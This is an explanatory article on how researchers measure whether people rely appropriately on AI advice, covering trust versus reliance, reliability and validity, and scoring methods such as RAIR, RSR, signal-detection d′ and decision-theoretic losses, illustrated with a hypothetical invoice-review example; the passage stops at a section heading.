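# Measuring how well people calibrate their reliance on AI

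## What is reliance calibration, and what would a valid test of it have to show?

Reliance calibration is a person's tendency to follow an AI system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Interest in it grew out of older research on automation, where operators sometimes left failing equipment in control and sometimes refused to use equipment that worked. People who check an AI's output can make the same two mistakes. Researchers can count these mistakes for one person on one task, but it is much less clear whether the count reflects a lasting trait that a test could measure and an employer could use.

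Suppose an AI system labels each invoice a hospital receives as valid or fraudulent, and Ana, a reviewer in the accounts office, accepts or overrides each label. Months later, an audit determines which invoices were fraudulent. Its findings are the ground truth, the known correct answers used to score both the AI's labels and Ana's decisions.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Ana's opinion of the system concerns trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that later work on AI cites for its definitions, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which Ana shows when she accepts the AI's label. Lee and See argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, but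 that other factors also influence this process. They therefore write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it.

People can rely on an AI they distrust and reject advice from one they trust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as "terrible at math" but used it anyway, because at two in the morning they had no one else to ask. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person can trust an advisor in general and still judge a particular piece of advice to be wrong. In their experiment, 200 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake ones with an AI's help. Among cases where the participant was first wrong and the AI right, explanations raised the share of switches to the AI's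 answer from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, while the average trust rating stayed near 4.4 on a seven-point scale. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, case by case. Accepting a wrong label is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition but notes that the term is not well defined in the literature. Schemmer and colleagues recount a rival view from automation research, in which always relying on a machine is appropriate if it is right 99 percent of the time and its operator 50 percent.

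The choice between these views depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. If it errs at random, nobody can pick out its mistakes, and a case-by-case score would penalise Ana for accepting errors that no reviewer could have caught. If it regularly misreads invoices from one foreign supplier, she can learn to catch them. A test of reliance calibration therefore needs errors that a careful person could detect. It also needs tasks that have correct answers. For the personal and moral advice in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), there may be no single correct answer, in which case researchers can observe reliance but can't score whether it is appropriate.

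The term "reliance calibration" has no settled definition. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) treats it as an ability to adjust how much weight one gives to human and AI contributions according to evidence of their competence. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, uses it more loosely for the way people divide mental work between themselves and an AI. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and what the automation can do, and "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in that capability. Ana's trust may be well calibrated but have poor resolution if she correctly believes that the system gets seven invoices in ten right but doesn't know which three are wrong.

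### Why the amount of reliance is not enough

Suppose that Ana acts on that belief and accepts exactly seven labels out of ten. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work through this case. Her rate of acceptance matches the AI's accuracy perfectly, yet her final decisions could be anything from flawless to worse than a coin toss:

| Wrong labels Ana accepts | Right labels Ana overrides | Correct final decisions |
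|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 40% |

If she cannot tell right labels from wrong ones at all, her expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent, 12 percentage points lower than if she had accepted every AI label.

Final accuracy alone has a similar defect. For a reviewer who cannot tell right labels from wrong ones, expected accuracy with this AI is 30 percent plus 0.4 times the percentage of labels accepted. Moving from 50 to 90 percent acceptance raises accuracy from 50 to 66 percent, even though the reviewer has learned nothing about where the AI fails. So a score has to separate discrimination (how well a person tells right advice from wrong) from acceptance bias (the person's general readiness to accept advice).

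A score for appropriate reliance can rise without evidence that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without (40.0 percent), and the effect of explanations on how often they accepted advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

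### AI literacy and metacognition

AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and skill in using and evaluating it, could plausibly lead people to rely on AI well. If Ana knows that the system learned mostly from domestic invoices, she has a reason to doubt its labels on foreign ones. But Verí measures knowledge and reliance separately, because well-informed people sometimes rely on AI badly, and someone who couldn't explain how the model works may still check its outputs diligently.

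Metacognition is a person's awareness of their own thinking. The part most relevant here is metacognitive sensitivity, or how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their incorrect ones. If Ana feels sure mostly when she is right, she knows when to keep her own answer. Confidence seems to influence reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered a question, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's answer. Across 206 trials where the two answers differed, higher confidence was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that this link is strongest when the first answer is correct. But Ana could judge her own answers perfectly without knowing when the AI fails, so a measure of metacognition cannot replace a measure of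 reliance.

### Reliability, and what a high alpha leaves open

Nobody can observe reliance calibration directly. If it exists, it is a latent construct, a property that researchers infer from what people answer or do. Any test score mixes the property with noise, such as a tiring morning or an unlucky batch of invoices. Revelle and Condon (2019), in *Reliability from α to ω*, define reliability as the fraction of the variance in scores that is not error:

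reliability = 1 − (error variance ÷ total variance)

If scores across a hospital's staff have a variance of 100, of which 30 is error, the test's reliability is 0.70. The standard deviation is 10, and the typical error in one person's score is 10 × √0.30, or about 5.5 points, so a reviewer who scored 64 may be no better than one who scored 60. Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Among experienced auditors, who differ less from one another, the real variance might be 30 instead of 70, and the same test with the same error variance would have a reliability of 0.50.

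One way to estimate a test's reliability is to give it to the same people twice and correlate the scores (test-retest reliability). Scores taken a few hours apart both reflect a person's passing mood as well as their lasting traits, whereas scores taken a year apart should have only the traits in common. Showing that reliance calibration is a lasting tendency therefore requires the longer interval.

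A cheaper way needs only one sitting. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a test go together. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r* with one another,

α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha rises with the length of a test, so eight items with an average correlation of 0.50 give the same alpha, 0.89, as four items with an average correlation of 0.67. A high alpha also doesn't guarantee that scores are stable over time. Lee and See report an internal consistency of 0.76 for a well-known scale of trust in other people, but a correlation of 0.56 when the same people took it again seven months later.

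Researchers often add a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions that could account for the correlations among many items. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) applied one to an eleven-item Trust in AI Scale. Theory had suggested three dimensions, but the researchers discarded that model for one with two: trust in the AI as if it were a person, and trust in its functioning. They also found that two items, one about caring for "our well-being" and one about concern for users' problems, were nearly paraphrases of each other. The alphas for the two dimensions were 0.94 and 0.95.

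The weakness of all these figures is that the questionnaire items paraphrase one another. Schemmer and colleagues drew on validated scales to measure trust with four items, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", and obtained an alpha of 0.89. The questionnaire may be good, but almost anyone who agrees with one of those sentences will agree with the other, so the alpha would be high whether or not the answers were related to what people do.

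In 2017 Andrew Maul tested an extreme case of this with meaningless questionnaires. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes how he took a scale on whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". Alpha was 0.91, and the factor analysis showed a clean structure. Alpha reached 0.96 both for items in placeholder Latin and for items with no text except a number. Maul concluded that researchers should expect such results from survey data by default.

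Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, thought this went too far. Researchers usually have to cut and reword items before a scale produces good statistics, and items from a random mix of questionnaires would be unlikely to do so. They argued that Maul's items did because the items were interchangeable, so whatever meaning a respondent gave the first one could carry over to the rest. The follow-up by Arias et al. gives this some support. Of 610 people who answered the gavagai items, 81.3 percent had given the word a meaning. When 548 other people answered items with invented adjectives, a factor model again fitted almost perfectly, but closer analysis found groups with different answering habits and no common dimension. There is little dispute that a high alpha does not show that a scale measures the property in its title, and Rhemtulla and colleagues recommend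 that researchers supplement self-report with measures of behaviour.

### Validity

Validity concerns what a score means and how it may be used. A test could be good enough to compare two groups of fifty reviewers but far too noisy to decide whether Ana keeps her job. Evidence for validity comes in several forms, and the HRI Scale Database, a reference site on questionnaires for human-robot interaction, gives standard definitions of them.

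Convergent validity means that a measure correlates with other measures of the same or a similar property. Verí describes a test of AI knowledge that correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test but at only 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy. This suggests convergent validity between the two tests, while the self-rating appears to measure something else.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure is not just another measure of something familiar. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) used one scale for trust in an AI translator and another for how humanlike it seemed, with alphas of 0.953 and 0.844. The researchers compared correlations between items from different scales with correlations between items from the same scale. The ratio approaches 1 when two scales are indistinguishable. Here it was 0.871, above the strict limit of 0.85 but below the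 looser one of 0.90. A further test favoured keeping the scales separate, but they were only barely distinct, which is a concern when their names suggest they measure such different things.

A measure has criterion validity if it agrees with an outcome that matters, and this is called predictive validity when the outcome comes later. A scale's name can badly mislead readers about which outcomes it predicts. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment with a "complacency" scale, which measures a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of the failures and low scorers 18.7 percent, the opposite of what the scale's name implies. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, though they offer this only as a possibility to investigate.

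Incremental validity is how much a measure adds to the information one already has. For example, the hospital might have a test of invoice-checking skill that correlates at 0.50 with later performance. If a new reliance test correlates at 0.30 with performance and at 0.60 with the skill test, it adds nothing, because its overlap with the skill test would by itself produce a correlation of 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 with performance. If the two tests correlated at only 0.20, using both would raise the explained share of the variance in performance from 25 to about 29 percent.

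### What a valid measure must show

Applied to reliance calibration, these ideas give four requirements.

1. Scores must repeat. A person should get a similar score weeks later and on fresh cases, since a reviewer who remembers last month's invoices is no longer judging the AI's labels.

2. Scores must agree with behaviour towards AI outputs for which the ground truth exists. A questionnaire has to predict such behaviour, and a performance test has to agree with a separate sample of it. The sample needs enough wrong outputs. If the AI is right on 38 cases out of 40, a person who accepts everything scores 95 percent, and only two cases can reveal the problem.

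3. Scores must be separable from skill at the task and from trust. Ana may reject a wrong label simply because she knows invoices well. A test that picks this up could still be useful in hiring, but it would be a test of invoice knowledge.

4. Scores must predict reliance on new tasks and new AI systems. Existing experiments were mostly not built to show this. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI, and the tasks differed so much that results may not be comparable. An employer who selects Ana for her score with this year's system will want to know how she will do when the hospital replaces it.

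## How is reliance scored against ground truth?

In most experiments that score reliance, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants judged each of 16 reviews, rated their confidence, saw the AI's label and could then change their answer. They weren't told during the 16 reviews which answers were right, so they couldn't adjust to the AI's record along the way.

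The first answer matters because people and AI systems often agree. If Ana first judges an invoice valid and the AI also labels it valid, her final answer will match the AI's label whether or not she relied on it. She has to choose between her own answer and the AI's only when they differ, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns against inferring reliance from cases where the first answer and the advice are the same.

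In the one-step version, participants see the question and the advice together and answer once. Schoeffer and colleagues focus on this version because many workplaces never ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. They also point out that people who commit to a first answer may cling to it. The two-step version may therefore be less like Ana's job, but it gives researchers more information. With one step, they can count how often she accepts right and wrong labels, but they can't tell whether the AI persuaded her or she would have given the same answer anyway.

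### Eight outcomes and three ways to name them

Suppose Ana labels 100 invoices, first alone and then after seeing an AI's labels. Alone, she is right on 60, and the AI is right on 80. Both are right on 46, only the AI is right on 34, only Ana is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. After seeing the AI's labels, she switches to them on 24 of the 34 invoices where only the AI was right. She also switches on 7 of the 14 where only she was right, and keeps her correct label on the other 7. Where they agree, she keeps her answer. She ends with 46 + 24 + 7 = 77 correct labels, which is 17 more than she got alone but 3 fewer than she would have got by accepting every AI label.

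Since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found three views of how to classify them:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Ana's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 6 |
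| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 7 |
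| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 46 |

Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view, which compares the final answer with the advice and ignores the first answer. Under this view, Ana over-relied on the AI for the six invoices that they both got wrong, even though it did not change her mind about any of them.

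Another 10 studies took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree. If Ana's first answer matches the advice and she keeps it, we can't tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she and the AI are both wrong and she then finds the right answer, she has followed neither her first judgement nor the advice, and Schemmer and colleagues treat this as collaboration instead of reliance.

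The dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Federico Cabitza and colleagues, concerns whether the AI's influence on people helps or harms them. Only two studies used it. Its labels can confuse readers who know the other views. For example, on 24 invoices Ana replaced her wrong answer with the AI's right one. A hospital would want her to do this, but in the dominance view it counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

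Researchers who agree that over-reliance is an error can still report very different amounts of it. Ana accepted 13 of the AI's 20 wrong labels, or 65 percent. Of the 14 wrong labels where her own first answer was right, she accepted 7, or 50 percent. A formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides those 7 cases by all 48 disagreements, which gives 15 percent. Schoeffer and colleagues also apply the term to a person's overall behaviour, when the share of advice they accept is larger than the share that is right. Ana over-relies by this definition, because her final answers match 83 of the AI's labels and only 80 of the labels were right.

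### Fractions and ratios

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports several of the common scores side by side. For Ana they come out as follows, with over-reliance and under-reliance in their traditional form:

| Score | Formula | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI ÷ all cases | 83/100 = 0.83 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 31/48 = 0.65 |
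| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers ÷ initial disagreements | 31/48 = 0.65 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 10/80 = 0.13 |
| RAIR (relative AI reliance) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 24/34 = 0.71 |
| RSR (relative self-reliance) | Right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 7/14 = 0.50 |

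The agreement and switch fractions measure the amount of reliance and need no ground truth. The same is true of weight of advice, which researchers use when the answer is a number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If Ana first estimates a fair price of €100, the AI suggests €200 and she settles on €150, the weight is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. (The appendix of Raees and Papangelis has this fraction upside down.) Whether 0.5 is a sensible weight depends on the true price.

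RAIR and RSR do use the ground truth, and both would be 1 for a person who relied perfectly. Either is easy to misread on its own. In the control group of Schemmer and colleagues, who saw the AI's labels without explanations, RSR was 72 percent. The paper takes this as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But RAIR was only 30 percent, so participants also kept 70 percent of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They switched in slightly under 30 percent of disagreements whether the advice was right or wrong, as one would expect of people who were reluctant to switch and could hardly tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice, from 55.5 to 53.9 percent.

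The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples of similar cases led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. This could happen just because examples make people more willing to switch to the AI's answer. Neither ratio alone separates discrimination from acceptance bias.

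### Signal detection

Signal detection theory was developed to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, and it offers such a separation. Imagine that each AI label leaves Ana with an impression of how believable it is. Right labels seem more believable on average, but the two kinds overlap. She accepts a label if her impression is above some threshold. If the impressions of right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width, her acceptance rates reveal both the distance between the curves (d′, her discrimination) and the position of her threshold (c, her acceptance bias):

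d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the person does not distinguish correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and a negative c means they lean toward accepting advice.

Ana accepted 70 of 80 right labels (87.5 percent) and 13 of 20 wrong ones (65 percent). Her d′ is therefore 1.150 − 0.385, or about 0.77, and her c is about −0.77, a strong bias to accept. Her colleague Ben accepts every label, so he shows no discrimination, yet he scores 80 percent and Ana scores 77. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call the success rate of someone who merely hands in the AI's output the "AI floor". Ana scores below this floor even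 though she has some ability to spot errors.

Ben's case also raises a technical problem, because z is infinite at 100 percent. A common correction adds half a case to each count of accepted labels and a whole case to each total. With 80 right labels and 20 wrong ones, this would give Ben a d′ of about 0.52, only because the two groups of labels differ in size. Researchers therefore have to separate out people who accept everything, or those people will be scored as moderately good judges.

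A third reviewer, Carla, shows a deeper problem. She knows invoices exactly as well as Ana but never looks at the AI's labels. Her final answers match 46 of the 80 right labels and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so the same formulas give her a d′ of 0.71, nearly as high as Ana's. In a yes/no task, anyone who knows the subject will agree with right advice more often than with wrong advice, even without seeing it. A d′ computed from all cases therefore reflects a lot of ordinary skill at the task.

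Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, avoid this by computing d′ only from cases where the person and the AI first disagree. In effect, they combine RAIR with 1 − RSR. The three reviewers then look like this:

| Reviewer | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR | d′, all cases | d′, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 77% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Ben (accepts everything) | 80% | 1 | 0 | None | None |
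| Carla (ignores the AI) | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | None |

Scoring only disagreements fits the idea of reliance better, though Ana's knowledge of invoices could still help her judge whether she or the AI is right. This method also assumes that people don't change their minds when the AI agrees with them.

Berger and colleagues applied the model to 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer 34 percent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a clear bias against accepting the AI's answer, the opposite of Ana's bias. The model can also be used to distinguish problems that need different remedies. In data on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent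 of the time and people alone 51 percent, so people could have gained a lot by accepting more advice. In data on book reviews, people and the AI were both highly accurate and the bias was close to neutral, so only better discrimination would have made much difference.

To test the model, the researchers compared giving people advice from an AI with having a person and the AI answer independently and a second person break ties. The model correctly predicted which procedure would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons, which is good evidence that it describes groups of people well. The comparisons did not measure whether one person's d′ stays the same from one test to the next.

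### Scoring by what was lost

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction that Ana's results illustrate. She did better than she would have alone but worse than the AI, so it seems that she should have relied on it more. But she accepted 13 wrong labels and rejected only 10 right ones, so her main fault seems to be over-reliance. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition mixes up the difficulty of knowing how often to follow the AI with the difficulty of knowing when to follow it.

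Their method compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and must choose one answer. In Ana's example, each correct label earns one point.

1. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following her own first answer. Here it is 80.

2. The benchmark is the best that the ideal decision-maker could achieve. Both answers are wrong on 6 invoices, so it is at most 94. The difference of 14 points is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers.

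3. A restricted benchmark assumes that the ideal decision-maker has to follow the AI in as many disagreements as Ana did, 31 of 48, but can choose which ones. The AI is right in all 31 of those chosen. In the other 17 Ana's own answer stands, and it is right in 14. With the 46 invoices that both got right, the total is 91.

4. Reliance loss is the gap between the two benchmarks, 94 − 91 = 3 points. Discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted benchmark and Ana's actual score, 91 − 77 = 14 points. Divided by the possible gain of 14, the losses are 0.21 and 1.00.

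Most of Ana's loss came from following the AI on the wrong invoices, and little from how often she followed it. She over-relies by the aggregate definition of Schoeffer and colleagues, but slightly under-relies by the definition of Guo and colleagues, because she followed the AI in 31 of the 48 disagreements and the ideal decision-maker would follow it in 34.

By the same calculation, Ben has no discrimination loss, because an ideal decision-maker who had to accept every label would also score 80. His entire shortfall of 14 points is reliance loss. But Ben accepted every label, so this result doesn't show whether he can tell right labels from wrong ones. Low discrimination loss is evidence of that ability only in people who accept some advice and reject some.

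The benchmark is hard to estimate. The figure of 94 assumes that the invoices contain enough information to settle every disagreement correctly. If the AI's errors were random, no such information would exist and the ideal decision-maker could do no better than 80. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they treat the observed data as the whole truth, as in the example. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group and check the result on data they held back. This takes a lot of data. Their illustration uses 4,000 decisions from 200 people, many more than one candidate could make in a test.

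The method seems most useful for interpreting experiments. Guo and colleagues reanalysed one in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions. In the hotel-review data, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. An experiment like that can't show much about how well people combine their own judgement with an AI's.

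### What changes the scores besides the person

Scores that describe a person should not change much when only the AI or the task changes. Suppose the hospital replaces its AI, and Ana still accepts 87.5 percent of right labels and 65 percent of wrong ones. Her d′ stays at 0.77, but her final accuracy depends on the AI. It would be 61 percent with an AI that is right half the time, 77 percent with the present one and 85 percent with an AI that is right 95 percent of the time. She would be more accurate than the AI if its accuracy were below about 74 percent, and less accurate if it were above that. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a final performance that is better than both the person's alone and the AI's alone. By this definition, Ana's behaviour is appropriate with the least accurate of the three AIs and inappropriate with the other two.

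The best acceptance bias also depends on the AI. If the AI is right on 80 percent of cases, the bell-curve model implies that Ana, with her d′ of 0.77, should accept about 97 percent of all labels. That is more than she accepts now, even though her c of −0.77 looks credulous. Accepting that many would bring her accuracy to 80.4 percent, barely above Ben's. It would therefore be a mistake for a test to mark down every departure from a neutral bias.

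Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, meant to allow comparisons across AI systems. Q measures where a person's final accuracy falls between the lowest and highest values possible for the amount of advice they accept. Ana accepted 83 labels, so she could have given anywhere from 63 to 97 correct answers. She gave 77, which makes her Q 14/34, or 0.41. The AI's accuracy is part of the formula and affects what a given Q means, although Schoeffer and colleagues write that it does not influence Q. Someone who accepts 83 percent of labels at random has an expected Q of 0.20 with Ana's AI, but would have 0.40 with one that was right only 60 percent of the time.

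The AI's accuracy doesn't directly affect RAIR or RSR, because each covers only one kind of disagreement, but it can affect them by changing how much people rely on the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to rely too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. This matters for the hotel-review scores because Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that an AI with 86 percent accuracy was right on exactly half of them. This selection gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, but people might rely differently on an AI that is rarely wrong. Without such a selection, there may be few cases to score. Ana's RSR comes from only 14 invoices, so chance affects it a good deal.

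Task difficulty affects the scores too. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the same high-ability participants had higher RAIR and RSR on complex cases than on simple ones. The differences were uncertain, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 1.2 to 15.8 percent for RAIR and 0.3 to 12.1 percent for RSR. Even so, they suggest that candidates who take tests of unequal difficulty are not directly comparable. The d′ from all cases is the most sensitive to difficulty. If Carla moved to an easier task where she was right 90 percent of the time, and her errors were unrelated to the AI's, her d′ would rise to about 2.6 even though she still ignored the advice.

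Errors that the person and the AI share can worsen some reliance scores even when the person handles disagreements just as well. Suppose that Ana and the AI are each as accurate as before, but are now both wrong on 14 invoices instead of 6. If her RAIR stays at 0.71 and her RSR at 0.50, her final accuracy falls only to about 75 percent. But her d′ from all cases drops from 0.77 to 0.27, because she accepts many more wrong labels that she would have chosen herself. Her reliance loss rises from 0.21 to 0.78, mainly because the possible gain from combining the two sets of answers has shrunk from 14 points to 6.

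RAIR and RSR avoid this distortion by leaving out shared errors. But if Ana misreads the same foreign invoices as the AI, her score then excludes the very cases where the hospital has no protection. Such overlap seems to be common. In Berger and colleagues' data, when an AI wrongly disagreed with a first person, a second person who had not seen its advice sided against it only 47 percent of the time. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71 percent of the time. The cases the AI got wrong were apparently harder for people too. Measuring what a reviewer adds to a particular AI therefore requires reporting shared errors alongside the reliance scores.

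### Long texts and questions without one right answer

All these scores assume that the AI gives one answer, which is either right or wrong. A chatbot may instead write three pages in which most statements are true, one is false and the argument has a gap. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a user can accept some parts of such a text and reject others, or agree with an argument but not with the recommendation it supports. Conversations also often take many turns, so there may be no clear point at which the user decides.

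One way around this is to divide the text into statements and plant some errors. Peh and colleagues, who have designed a test of AI use, apply signal detection to this kind of checking. The signal is now an error, so correcting an error counts as a success and changing a true statement counts as a false alarm. Suppose a report contains 10 false statements and 40 true ones, and Ana corrects 6 of the false ones and alters 4 of the true ones. Her d′ for finding errors is z(0.60) − z(0.10), or about 1.5. This score again partly reflects knowledge of the subject. Counting the statements as 50 separate trials would also overstate the evidence, because a reader who misunderstands the report may get many of them wrong together. Peh and colleagues recommend treating questions about one shared text as a single unit.

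Other proposals measure how much AI text people adopt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting the words or suggestions a user takes from the AI, or measuring how far the final version departs from the user's own draft. These methods don't need ground truth, but like the switch fraction, they measure only how much people rely on the AI, so a user who copies flawless text gets the same score as a user who copies bad text.

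Sometimes the question has a right answer but the person has no first answer to give. *Do Students Rely on AI?* analysed 315 conversations between university students and ChatGPT during quizzes. Students who are still learning the material may ask for help before they have formed a view, so the researchers instead coded four things: whether ChatGPT's response was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it and whether the submitted answer was right. This suits real use better than requiring an artificial first guess. However, a student who already knew the answer and one who learned it from ChatGPT can receive the same codes.

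For advice on careers or relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by outcomes. Over-reliance would mean relying on the AI and not getting the desired result, perhaps weeks later. Under-reliance would mean not relying on the AI and failing when its advice alone would have led to success. But good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had followed advice they rejected. Moral questions may have no agreed result to wait for. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* instead studies how people choose between AI advisers that differ in how their decisions and reasons match the person's values.

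## Do behavioural scores give the same answer twice?

Ana's scores come from one batch of 100 invoices. If she checked another batch next month, with the same AI and the same skill, her scores would differ somewhat by chance. The hospital needs to know by how much, because a gap between two reviewers means little if a single reviewer's scores vary as much from batch to batch.

### What 14 cases can show

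Ana's RSR of 0.50 comes from the 14 invoices on which only she was right at first. If those 14 decisions were independent of one another, the standard error of the score (its typical chance error) would be

√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.13

A 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 0.24 to 0.76, so in the long run Ana might keep her right answers against wrong advice anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the time. Her RAIR comes from 34 invoices and has a smaller standard error of 0.08. Her d′ from disagreements is 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.40 that combines the errors in both scores. These 100 invoices therefore do not establish that she can tell right labels from wrong ones when she and the AI disagree.

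Experiments often collect fewer cases per person than this. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calculated RAIR and RSR from 50 predictions that each participant made with AI advice. For a participant with Ana's accuracy and her AI, only 7 of those 50 would count towards the RSR. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw 8 wrong labels, so someone who was right without advice about 55 percent of the time would have had four or five cases for the RSR.

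A person whose first answers all happen to match the AI's has no cases to score, so both ratios become 0 ÷ 0. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* sets both scores to 50 percent for such participants. This does little harm to a group average if such participants are rare. In a hiring test, it would give a middling score to a candidate whose answers gave no evidence of good or poor reliance.

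The reliability of the RSR also depends on how much people really differ. Suppose that reviewers' true RSRs, the scores they would get from an endless supply of similar invoices, have a standard deviation of 0.13. Real differences and chance then contribute about equally to the observed scores, and the reliability is about 0.50. That standard deviation is only an assumption, but it allows a calculation of how much a longer test would help. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test that is *m* times as long, if the added cases resemble the old ones:

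new reliability = *m* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × old reliability)

| Invoices checked | Cases for the RSR | Standard error of an RSR of 0.50 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 28 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 56 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 900 | 126 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

A candidate could hardly check 900 invoices in an afternoon. Planting more wrong labels would shorten the test, but it could also change how much candidates rely on the AI.

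Researchers can also use the formula to estimate reliability from a single sitting. They divide the test into two halves, correlate the half-scores and correct for each half being shorter than the whole (*Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, 2020). With *m* = 2, a correlation of 0.33 between halves implies a reliability of 0.50 for the full test. But the person's mood that day affects both halves, so this split-half method can't show that scores are stable over time. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* examined a battery of tasks that more than 250 people completed over several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, but the researchers concluded that measuring a stable trait may take more than one session.

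### The reliability paradox

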